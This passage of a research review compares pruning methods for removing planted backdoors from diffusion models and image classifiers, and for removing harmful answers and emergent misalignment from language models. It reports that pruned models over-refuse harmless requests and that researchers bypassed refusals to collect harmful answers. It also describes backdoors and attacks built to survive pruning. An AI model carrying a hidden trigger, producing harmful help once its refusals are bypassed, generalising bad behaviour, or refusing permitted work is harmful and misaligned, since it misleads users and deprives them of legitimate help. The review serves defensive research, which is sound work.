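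The two procedures must have differed in more than physical removal, because a channel that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, just like a missing channel. For example, a bias may have remained, or a later normalisation layer may have added a constant to the zeroed channel. Many diffusion networks also normalise channels in groups, so zeroing one channel rescales the others in its group. Fine-tuning could also matter if it followed only the physical removal.

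Using absolute scores may also have contributed, because they can select channels that suppress a backdoor. Some channels may keep the attacker's picture from appearing when the trigger is absent, and deleting one of them would make the picture appear without the trigger, as happened here. One model is too little evidence to show that this was the cause, but the result shows why a repair needs to be checked on ordinary noise as well as triggered noise.

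The attack success rate also depends on how a successful attack is defined. When the target is a single picture, Jiang and colleagues count an output as a success only if its mean squared error from the target is below 0.001. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser limit of 0.05. Under the strict limit, an altered but recognisable copy of the cat could count as a successful repair. The sample pictures Jiang and colleagues publish from three repaired models show no trace of the target, so altered copies are probably not common, but the attack success rate alone could not rule them out.

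### What random channels or fine-tuning alone might have done

The closest thing to a control in the Diff-Cleanse experiments is Diff-Pruning limited to 2 per cent of the channels, which left the backdoor largely intact. Deleting that many channels is therefore not enough by itself to remove the backdoor. If those models were also fine-tuned, the result is also evidence that fine-tuning alone does not explain the repair.

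But Diff-Pruning is easier to beat than random choice, because it picks the channels whose deletion should disturb the network least. A random 2 per cent would include some very important channels, and deleting them might disrupt the backdoor along with everything else. So we can't estimate how many random channels it would take from the 5 to 13 per cent that Diff-Pruning needed.

Choosing channels at random works almost as well as using a Taylor score in diffusion models, at least for compression. After Fang and colleagues pruned and retrained their models, an ordinary Taylor score gave an FID (lower is better) only 0.06 below that of random choice on both CIFAR-10 and face images. On faces, weight magnitude did worse than random choice. Inheriting trained weights mattered much more than which channels the researchers kept. A network of the same shape as the pruned CIFAR-10 model, trained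 from scratch for the same number of steps, had an FID of 9.88, compared with 5.62 for random pruning.

Zhang and colleagues ran both of the missing controls in a related setting, model merging, where the weights of two models are averaged and the result may inherit a backdoor from either. Their defence, which does not use Taylor scores, disturbs the input in several fixed ways, measures how strongly and consistently each block of layers responds, and shrinks the suspicious blocks' weights towards those of a trusted earlier model.

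In one test, plain averaging of two backdoored models left the attack success rate at 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' defence reduced it to zero with an FID of 57. Three matched random choices of blocks also reduced it to zero, with FIDs between 56 and 95. Choosing the blocks carefully made good image quality more dependable but was not needed to remove the backdoor. The same could be true of Diff-Cleanse, although shrinking whole blocks is much coarser than deleting a few channels.

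Fine-tuning on clean pictures was less reliable. Averaging left a strong backdoor in three cases, all involving BadMerging, an attack designed to survive averaging. In these cases, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 0.2 per cent, from 100 to 92, and from 48 to 14. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, averaging alone eliminated the backdoor in every case but one, where the success rate was 0.2 per cent. These tests therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning alone would remove the backdoors that Jiang and colleagues studied, but they suggest that such backdoors are fragile, although averaging changes every weight in the network.

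A backdoor can also survive both pruning and fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this on models that generate molecules. It deleted the units least active on clean data, then fine-tuned the models for five epochs. The attack success rate was still 95 per cent with a tenth of the units deleted. With three-tenths deleted, it was 54 per cent, and only 86 per cent of the molecules generated without the trigger were chemically valid.

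The evidence is mixed, so a control for Diff-Cleanse that deleted random channels could have come out either way. If random deletion had failed to remove the backdoor, that would have been good evidence that the score finds channels the backdoor needs. If it had removed the backdoor but damaged the images more than deletion by score, the score would have helped by sparing useful channels. If it had removed the backdoor with no extra damage, the score would have been unnecessary.

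Jiang and colleagues ran the procedure once on each model, which adds to the uncertainty. They argue that the large number of models makes the results reliable. That is reasonable for the averages, but it doesn't show whether a different batch of 16 pictures would select the same channels in the same model. They also chose the smallest cut that worked, which adds uncertainty because it requires checking after each cut whether the backdoor is gone. A real defender would have to check with a reconstructed trigger, and for two kinds of TrojDiff target those triggers worked only 71 to 73 per cent of the time even before pruning.

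The backdoors did not return during 40 epochs of fine-tuning on clean pictures. This is a mild test of whether the removal is permanent, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how quickly a few triggered examples would bring a backdoor back.

### Later defences

Some later work concentrates on finding the trigger. *PureDiffusion* (2024) reconstructs it by calculating how far it shifts the network's predictions at each timestep. It takes this approach partly because earlier reconstructions were often poor and failed on complicated shapes. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) classes both PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse as methods that depend on reconstructing the trigger. Judging by Jiang and colleagues' trials with weak triggers, a poor reconstruction is a bigger problem for detecting a backdoor than for pruning it.

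Other defences deal with text-to-image models, where the trigger can be a word in the prompt instead of a pattern in the noise. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) uses knowledge distillation to make a model unlearn such triggers. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) also uses unlearning.

*MosaicDiff* (2025), a newer compression method, argues that Diff-Pruning's version of the Taylor score works only for light pruning, because a single pruned network has to serve every timestep. This limitation matters little for backdoor removal, which needs only light pruning. Both *MosaicDiff* and *OBS-Diff*, which adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon to diffusion models, base their pruning on the Hessian instead of the gradient. Adding a second-order term to the Taylor score could also help with backdoor removal. In the one-pixel example, the first-order score predicts that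 deleting the channel will lower the loss by 0.5, and adding the second-order term corrects this to the true value of 0.25.

Two later comparisons of defences leave out Diff-Cleanse. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks nine attacks and four defences, including Elijah but no pruning method. Zhang and colleagues cite Diff-Cleanse but test a different pruning method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Chou and colleagues had found very sensitive to its settings. Pruning reduced the attack success rate to zero in every case, but its average FID on CIFAR-10 was 243, compared with 50 for Zhang and colleagues' own defence. Zhang and colleagues warn that FID depends on the model, the number of pictures and the sampling procedure, so these values can be compared with each other but not with the much lower ones that Fang and colleagues report.

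## Removing planted backdoors from image classifiers

Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers for longer than in diffusion models, and have tried many ways of ranking channels for deletion. Most of these rankings need only clean images. The ranking most similar to the Taylor score uses gradients on triggered images but doesn't multiply them by the weights. Classifier studies are therefore only indirect evidence about the Taylor score, but they show when deleting channels can remove a backdoor.

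### Choosing channels without the trigger

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets channels that are nearly inactive on clean images, because backdoors seemed to occupy spare capacity. The method records each channel's average output on these images in the last convolutional layer, then deletes the channels with the lowest averages first until accuracy on clean images falls below a limit. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images.

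Deleting channels, with no other repair, and stopping once accuracy had dropped by about 4 per cent cut attack success from 99 per cent to 0 on a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77 to 13 per cent on a speech recogniser, and from 98 to 35 per cent on a traffic-sign detector. But attack success dropped sharply only after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's channels had been deleted. The first channels deleted were also inactive on triggered inputs, so low activation does not reliably identify the backdoor channels. A channel that outputs zero on every clean image also has a Taylor score of zero on clean data, which makes this method similar to ordinary compression. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that evades the method by concentrating normal and backdoor behaviour in the same channels.

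Dunnett and colleagues describe three later methods in their survey of defences. One is Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which perturbs the channels' weights and biases by scaling them up or down, within a limit, to reduce accuracy on clean images as much as possible. Backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to this perturbation and tend to misclassify images as the attacker's class. ANP then learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter, chosen to keep the loss on clean images low both with and without the perturbation, and deletes the filters with low multipliers.

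For small disturbances, ANP is close to a Taylor score on clean data. Scaling a channel by 1 + ξ changes the loss by about ξ times its gate gradient, so the worst change within ±ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's absolute value. But the survey used a large ε of 0.4, and ANP disturbs all the channels together. ANP also deletes sensitive channels only if the network can still classify clean images without them, whereas compression would keep any channel with a high score.

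CLP needs no images. It arranges each filter's weights as a matrix and computes the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input of length 1. A trigger is often a small change to an image that has to produce a large change in the output, so CLP deletes filters whose value is far above the average for their layer. In the original experiments, this value correlated strongly with how much a trigger changed each filter's output. According to the survey, however, most filters responded to the trigger to some degree, and the filters didn't form two distinct groups.

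RNP first trains the network to misclassify clean images. It then freezes the damaged weights and learns a multiplier for each filter to restore accuracy on clean images. It switches off some filters during this recovery and deletes those same filters from the original network. The idea is that the first step damages the parts of the network that classify clean images but leaves the backdoor intact, so the backdoor filters hinder recovery. According to the survey, the evidence for this comes from a narrow range of settings.

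In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues compared all four rankings with the channels whose output changed most when they added the trigger. None of the four matched those channels as well as the paper's own ranking, which measures how far each channel's weights move while the network unlearns clean images. The comparison tests whether a method finds channels that respond to the trigger. Some of those channels may not be needed for the backdoor, because a channel can respond strongly without affecting the network's answer if its output has little effect on later layers.

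### Gradients on triggered images

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, assume that the defender can add the trigger to clean images. They compute the cross-entropy loss on these triggered images with their correct labels, and score each filter by its average absolute gradient:

score = Σ|g| ÷ number of weights in the filter.

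The method sets the weights and bias of the highest-scoring filter to zero, then uses separate validation data to measure clean accuracy and the loss on triggered images. It recomputes the scores and repeats until clean accuracy falls below a limit or the loss has not improved for a set number of rounds. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on all the clean and triggered images, with correct labels for both.

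A score based only on the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the weights, while a Taylor score estimates the effect of removing them. Suppose one weight is 0.01 with a gradient of 5, and another is 2 with a gradient of 1. The gradient score ranks the first weight higher, but to first order, setting it to zero lowers the loss by only 0.05, compared with 2 for the second.

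Because this score is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether deleting a weight would weaken or strengthen the backdoor. The second weight would have the same score if its gradient were −1, but deleting it would then strengthen the backdoor.

Batch normalisation also biases the method towards filters with small weights. It rescales each channel's output, so two filters can have the same effect with weights of different sizes, but the filter whose weights are half as large has gradients twice as large. Multiplying each gradient by its weight would remove this bias.

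Using the correct labels is an advantage, though, and a Taylor score could use them too. In the earlier example of a confident backdoor with a lead of 7 points, the first-order score was far too small because it used the attacker's label. With the correct label, the network is confidently wrong, so the gradient is large. The score then predicts that removal will lower the loss by 7.0, close to the true fall of 6.3. Diff-Cleanse gains in a similar way by measuring error against plain noise.

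Dunnett and colleagues tested four attacks. BadNets adds a small patch, Blended overlays a faint picture, LF adds a smooth low-frequency pattern, and BPP reduces the image's colour depth. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 images per class, and the researchers ran every test five times with different images. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, the average attack success rates were:

| Attack | Before repair | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
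| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 94.8% | 13.2% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 31.5% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| LF | 99.0% | 37.5% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| BPP | 99.9% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 43.6% |

When two images per class were available, the method used one for scoring and fine-tuning and the other for validation. It therefore ranked every filter in the network from ten images and their triggered copies, but clean accuracy stayed between 86 and 90 per cent. FT-SAM, a leading fine-tuning method, removed more of the backdoor in each case but reduced clean accuracy to between 39 and 69 per cent.

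More data did not solve the problem with BPP, and the results varied widely between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean images per class brought this backdoor down to 2.4 per cent, so it is not especially hard to remove. On a 19-layer network of a different design, the gradient method also left 22 to 33 per cent of the BadNets attack at every amount of data.

Where the method succeeded, it's unclear how much the choice of filters contributed. Every result includes fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, which teaches the network directly to ignore the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues report no results from before fine-tuning and no control that pruned random filters. They also didn't try multiplying the gradients by the weights, so we can't tell whether a Taylor score would have done better.

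### Large weights that clean images barely need

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, set each filter of several backdoored networks to zero and measured the change in loss, once on clean images and once on triggered images with the attacker's label. This change, which they call the filter's saliency, is the actual effect of removing the filter rather than an estimate.

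Removing some filters raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss, so those filters served both tasks. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same effect on the clean loss. Li and colleagues explain this by weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. A filter with large weights therefore probably helps reduce the loss, and if removing it barely raises the clean loss, it may be serving a backdoor.

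They turned this into a test for backdoored networks. To save time, they replaced the measured saliency with a first-order Taylor score on clean images, took its absolute value and rescaled it within each layer. The test measures the correlation between the ranking of filters by score and their ranking by weight size, then makes the network unlearn clean images and measures the correlation again. It drops sharply in a backdoored network but remains mostly intact in a clean one. The average detection rate over six attacks was 98 per cent.

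A Taylor score can therefore be useful without the trigger, as a measure of how much clean images account for a filter's size. But Li and colleagues computed it only for the clean loss, so their results don't show how well it predicts a filter's contribution to the backdoor. They had already measured the filters' true effects on triggered images, so they could have tested this fairly easily.

To repair the networks, they learned multipliers that penalise large weights, and deleted 30 filters per network. This cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100 per cent to an average of 4.0 per cent across ten attacks, with 92.2 per cent accuracy on clean images. It worked less well on two attacks designed to be hard to detect, which still succeeded 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that such attacks can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are easily confused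 with unneeded filters. The link between backdoor filters and large weights is also weaker in networks trained with little weight decay.

### Pruning compared with fine-tuning

For their survey, Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments with 16 defences, eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. No later pruning method beat Fine-Pruning's overall median performance, although ANP and CLP came close, and Fine-Pruning has the advantage of a fine-tuning stage. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning at removing backdoors, and both reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat. FT-SAM trains the network to stay accurate when its weights are disturbed, while SAU trains it on artificial images that imitate triggered ones.

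A shortage of data affected pruning less than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so it easily overfits a handful of images, whereas most pruning methods only remove channels.

A newer pruning method, from *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), has closed much of the gap. It learns two opposite ways of pruning the same network. The first is trained to keep clean accuracy and remove the backdoor, and the second to destroy clean accuracy and keep the backdoor. Neither prunes channels needed for both clean classification and the backdoor. The method also uses the second pruned version to generate artificial triggered images, so the defender needs only clean ones.

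They tested the method on the survey's 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network design and share of poisoned data. The table gives median percentages. The recovery shortfall is how far accuracy on triggered images falls below the network's original clean accuracy, as a share of that accuracy.

| Method | Images per class | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost | Recovery shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
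| Fine-Pruning | 2 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 66.5 |
| ANP | 2 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| RNP | 2 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Invertible masks | 2 | 5.6 | 17.3 | 38.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 55.3 |
| SAU | 2 | 1.9 | 23.5 | 57.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | 100 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
| ANP | 100 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| RNP | 100 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 89.6 |
| Invertible masks | 100 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
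| SAU | 100 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 37.1 |

With two images per class, invertible masks left slightly more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did but restored far more correct answers on triggered images. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM was better on all three measures. The older pruning methods preserved clean accuracy, but often because they had barely changed the network.

In *CL-Guard* (2026), Xiao, Huang and colleagues combine unit selection with retraining. Their selection method isn't a Taylor score, although they describe it as gradient-based. It works back through the layers from the network's output on clean images, giving each unit credit according to its contribution. The method treats about 60 per cent of the units as critical, trains the network with the others masked, and then gradually restores some of the masked weights. With a tenth of the clean training data, CL-Guard reduced average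 attack success across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.6 per cent, compared with 8.0 for FT-SAM and 23.2 for Fine-Pruning. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 2.1, 33.5 and 37.8 per cent across nine attacks.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a control with randomly selected units. It left more of the backdoor and gave lower clean accuracy, so the choice of units mattered. However, they suggest that retraining around random units may also help a network forget a backdoor.

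The same method can perform very differently from one paper to the next, so small differences between published results mean little. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with similar 18-layer networks, ANP left an attack success rate of 1 per cent in Li and colleagues' tests, 6 per cent in Lin and colleagues' and 86 per cent in Xiao and colleagues'. The worst result came with the most clean data, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues adjusted the settings of rival methods to suit each attack, which a real defender could not do without a way to measure attack success. The other two papers used a standard benchmark's recommended or default settings, and their results still differed.

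### When the backdoor shares channels with the main task

Lin and colleagues tested how much backdoor channels also contribute to the main task by zeroing the highest-ranked ones, without fine-tuning, until attack success fell to almost nothing. Clean accuracy dropped from over 90 per cent to between 70 and 76, but only to between 81 and 83 when they zeroed just the weights that had changed most within the chosen channels. The channels evidently contained weights needed to classify clean images, so structured pruning was too coarse to separate the two tasks fully.

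Fine-tuning the second version on clean images, which contained no triggers, restored accuracy to about 91 per cent but partly restored the backdoor, raising attack success from zero to between 1.7 and 7.6 per cent. Penalising large gradients during fine-tuning kept attack success between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. In another test by Lin and colleagues, RNP removed nearly every backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet but reduced average clean accuracy from 56 to 32 per cent.

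*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where pruning failed completely. The network had five fully connected layers of 512 units and classified internet traffic as normal or malicious. Changing a counter in the first packet of a connection by one triggered the backdoor, which made the network classify an attack as normal traffic. Deleting the least active units from all the layers, only the first or only the last did not remove the backdoor. Deleting too many units only made the network worse at classifying traffic.

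To find out why, Bachl and colleagues measured how closely each unit's activity followed the presence of the trigger. If the backdoor had its own units, the correlations would have been close to 0 or 1. Many were in between, which suggests that most units served both the backdoor and the network's normal task. Fine-tuning also did little to remove the backdoor, and it took more computation than training a new network.

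The same paper includes a more successful repair of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts an example through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The researchers deleted the leaves that clean traffic rarely or never reached. On one dataset, where triggered inputs followed their own path through the trees, this almost eliminated the backdoor and kept accuracy above 99 per cent. On the other, where some ordinary traffic also had a varying counter and followed the same path, the backdoor still worked about 30 per cent of the time.

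A Taylor score computed on triggered traffic might have ranked the network's units better than ranking them by low activity did, but deleting units that served both tasks would still have harmed ordinary detection. The score is most likely to help when the defender has the real trigger or a good imitation, when there are enough images for a stable ranking, and when the backdoor is concentrated in channels that matter little for clean inputs. The defender can partly check the first two conditions in advance, but can usually check the third only by deleting the channels and measuring what else is lost.

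## Removing harmful responses and emergent misalignment from language models

A language model learns to write harmful answers during ordinary training, from text that also teaches it grammar and facts. Unlike with a planted backdoor, there is therefore no known answer to check a score against. The main evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, whose method, B-TAP, scores individual weights rather than channels. One hidden unit in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights, and B-TAP can delete one of them and keep the rest. Its results therefore don't show that deleting whole channels would work as well.

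### Choosing which weights to delete

The target data are each model's own answers to requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The models would normally refuse these requests, so the researchers bypassed refusal to get answers. They computed scores on 412 requests and kept another 100 for choosing settings. The preservation data are 412 ordinary instructions with answers, none of them about safety. Using only 128 instructions worked less well, and using more than 412 brought no meaningful gain.

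B-TAP selects the weights with the highest signed scores on the harmful answers as candidates, protects the weights with the highest absolute scores on the ordinary answers, and sets the remaining candidates to zero. For Qwen2.5 32B, the candidates were the top 0.0007 per cent of weights and the protected set was the top 0.007 per cent. B-TAP deleted 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters across the three main models (8 to 32 billion parameters).

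Scoring worked much better when the examples were plain text, without the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's in a chat model's input. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers shift the score towards weights that process the format of a conversation instead of its content.

Weights at the opposite end of the ranking should suppress harmful answers, and deleting them did make the models more harmful. A first-order score can get the sign of a large change wrong, but here the sign was right often enough to separate the weights that promote harmful answers from those that suppress them.

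### How far harmfulness fell

Orgad and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 for an answer that fully helps with the harmful request. The table shows how much pruning reduced this score.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal bypassed in one way | 92% | 96% | 94% |
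| Refusal bypassed in two ways at once | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| Very long prompts | 44% | 93% | 95% |
| After further training on harmless data | 88% | 59% | 32% |

The first two rows make the results look somewhat better than they are, because they come from the 100 requests used to choose settings. They show the best setting that lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by at most 5 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 150 new requests covering five kinds of harm, including malware, privacy violations and hate speech. With both bypasses in place, Llama's score on these fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46, so the largest model still gave a good deal of harmful help under the strongest test.

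Llama was particularly weak against very long prompts. At the greatest length, pruning reduced its score from 0.43 to 0.24. At one intermediate length, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the intact one, 0.25 compared with 0.22, though that difference could be noise. Both pruned Qwen models scored below 0.05 at every length. Pruning reduced scores by 76 to more than 99 per cent against several other ways of bypassing refusal.

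Orgad and colleagues found that pruning a model to reduce one kind of harmful response also reduced others. They computed scores on one category of harmful request, excluding every example that also belonged to a second category, and then tested the pruned model on the second. The weights selected for two kinds of harm also overlapped more with each other than with weights selected for answering factual questions. The method needed at least about 50 examples, because pruning with scores from smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities.

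The models' general abilities declined a little. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy on a set of language-understanding tests fell from 63 to 58 per cent in Llama and from 66 to 62 in Qwen.

The pruned model could score low on harmfulness without giving a sensible reply. Some of its answers to harmful requests were refusals, but others were vague fragments or one letter repeated over and over. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers to these requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75. Its answers to factual questions stayed coherent, so the damage was fairly specific to harmful requests.

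### Deleting other weights instead

Deleting random weights, matched to the selected ones by size and weight matrix, left both harmfulness and general abilities almost unchanged in all three models. As a second control, Orgad and colleagues kept the selected weights and deleted the same number ranked just below them. This reduced harmfulness, but consistently by less than deleting the selected weights. The difference was small in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew as the tests became harder. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also impaired instruction following more.

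The random control shows that deleting a few weights per million at random does not work. The next-ranked control is more informative because it shows that the order near the top of the ranking also matters. Neither control shows that the selected set is the only one that would work.

A different score can pick almost entirely different weights. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to make models answer honestly when instructed to lie. They gave each model the same questions with instructions to answer truthfully or falsely, and measured how active each weight's input was in the two cases. One rule ranked weights by their size times a weighted difference in this activity. Another ranked weights separately for each instruction and chose those that ranked near the top for false answers but not for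 truthful ones. At most 4 per cent of all the weights chosen by either rule were chosen by both. Editing by the first rule raised the rate of honest answers by 13.6 percentage points more than editing by the second. Neither rule uses gradients, and lying on instruction is a different behaviour from giving harmful answers, but the result is a reason not to treat B-TAP's selection as *the* weights responsible for harmful answers.

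### Weights spread through the layers

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the effect of deleting the selected weights comes from one part of the network. They deleted only the selected weights in the first half of the layers, then only those in the second half. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the harmfulness score was 0.70 with the first group deleted, 0.63 with the second group deleted, and 0.13 with both deleted. Since the score can't exceed 1, deleting both groups must have lowered it by more than the two separate reductions added together.

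Each group may compensate when the other is removed, as with the paired channels, where removing either one alone changes nothing. Or measured harmfulness may change little until the damage is large enough to break the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case a researcher who tested one half of the network at a time would have found almost no effect.

In Llama, by contrast, deleting only the selected weights in the first half of the network gave a score of 0.41, close to the 0.35 from deleting all of them, while deleting those in the second half had no effect. But no quarter of the network within the best half-sized block of layers was enough on its own. In all three models, refusal depended on a much narrower band of neighbouring layers.

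### What alignment training changes

Language models first learn to predict text, and alignment training then teaches them to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. Harmful answers were usually easier to prune from aligned models. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 92 per cent in the aligned version of Llama but by only 48 per cent in the version trained just to predict text, when refusal was bypassed with one particular method and TriviaQA accuracy fell by at most 5 points.

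OLMo 3 7B is useful because its developers released a copy of the model from each training stage. The table shows the reductions under the same limit on lost accuracy.

| Training stage | One bypass | Two bypasses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage of text prediction | 37% | not tested |
| After training on longer texts | 70% | not tested |
| After imitating example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After learning to prefer the better of two answers | 98% | 83% |
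| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

At the third stage, a model with one bypass could still refuse, and pruning raised its refusal rate from 46 to 96 per cent. With both bypasses, much of the apparent improvement disappeared. Pruning could not easily remove harmful answers without relying on refusal until after preference training. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment first adds refusal, which blocks harmful answers, and then concentrates the ability to produce them in a compact set of weights.

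The table fits that account but doesn't establish it. Each stage builds on the one before, so the effect of preference training can't be separated from that of longer training, and the researchers say a controlled comparison is needed. Mistral 7B supports the idea that safety training matters. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe, and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12 per cent with both bypasses. The Qwen models fit the account less well, because pruning worked well even on versions that had only learned to predict text. Those versions already refused 40 to 48 per cent of the requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that their training text included examples of aligned behaviour.

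The results also depended on model size. The method could not separate harmful answers from general ability at all in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could in a 7-billion-parameter model, but accuracy fell considerably. The separation was cleanest in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The experiments did not include larger models, and the largest current models are much bigger than these.

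### Refusing harmless requests

After pruning, Llama refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about money, up from 2 per cent, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86 to 12 per cent. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14-billion-parameter model began 73 per cent of its answers with an apology and the 32-billion-parameter model began 46 per cent that way, which the intact models never did. Most of this deterioration did not show up in the general benchmarks.

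Pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. Once the researchers bypassed this refusal, the models retained most of their ability to explain. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanation quality had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both models still identified most harmful requests, but Llama also labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent.

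Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful text and understanding harm depend on different weights. Pruning removed far more harmful answers than explanations, which supports this conclusion, although Llama's false alarms suggest the separation is incomplete.

### Relearning the behaviour

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, so the knowledge behind those answers had survived. The recovery was less complete than StrongREJECT scores suggested. Orgad and colleagues asked another language model to rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. Intact models given the same fine-tuning had a median rating of 9, while pruned models gave many more answers rated 4 or below. For example, when asked to design a tool for writing fake business reviews, an intact Llama described the tool's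 features in detail, whereas the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT gave these answers similar scores, 0.95 and 0.81.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the effect. After one pass through a set of ordinary instructions, the pruned version of the largest model scored 0.15 and the intact version 0.22, the 32 per cent reduction shown in the first table. Someone who prunes a model and then lets customers fine-tune it could lose much of the benefit even if nobody intends harm.

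Orgad and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and a way to study how models are organised, not as a defence ready for use. They chose settings to show that harmful answers can be separated from other abilities, and did not try to reduce harmful answers as far as possible. Shapira and colleagues later applied the same method to sycophancy, with a fixed budget of 1,000 weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) do propose pruning as a practical safety measure. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, they remove parameters associated with unsafe behaviour, using a score that needs no gradients.

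### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes the original case, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to assert that AI is superior to humans. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports has the same effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

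Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent this spread by pruning a model before anyone fine-tuned it. For each of the three kinds of advice, they had 6,000 examples:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples.
2. Have that copy answer the other 1,000 questions.
3. Score the weights on these answers, and delete the selected weights from the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and compare it with the copy.

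They then asked both models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly misaligned and unrelated to the fine-tuning topic. For example, after training on extreme-sports advice, the unpruned model suggested selling counterfeit goods with fake reviews, while the pruned model suggested buying cheap items and reselling them.

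Pruning reduced the rate of such answers, even when the weights to delete were chosen using a different kind of advice from that used in the later fine-tuning. The results across subjects are stronger evidence than those within a subject, because the researchers picked the settings that worked best when the two subjects were the same. Deleting a matched random set of weights had no effect. General abilities mostly survived, though pruning with the extreme-sports data noticeably reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding ability.

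Pruning limited how far the narrow behaviour spread, but the model could still learn to give the bad advice. Blocking that learning would also have prevented the spread, so Orgad and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed the narrow behaviour on the same 1,000 questions used for scoring. The pruned and unpruned models learned it about equally well.

Deleting the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so the two problems seem largely distinct. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a model with emergent misalignment, which gave bad answers to innocent questions but barely changed its response to openly harmful requests.

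### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) investigated whether whole units, rather than scattered weights, carry emergent misalignment. They looked for attention heads that do so in a Qwen model with three billion parameters, using the same three kinds of advice. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the original's internal state towards the pattern typical of misaligned answers. They did not use a Taylor score.

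Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tuned models, out of 368 candidates. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. The rates of emergent misalignment were:

| Fine-tuning data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
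| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
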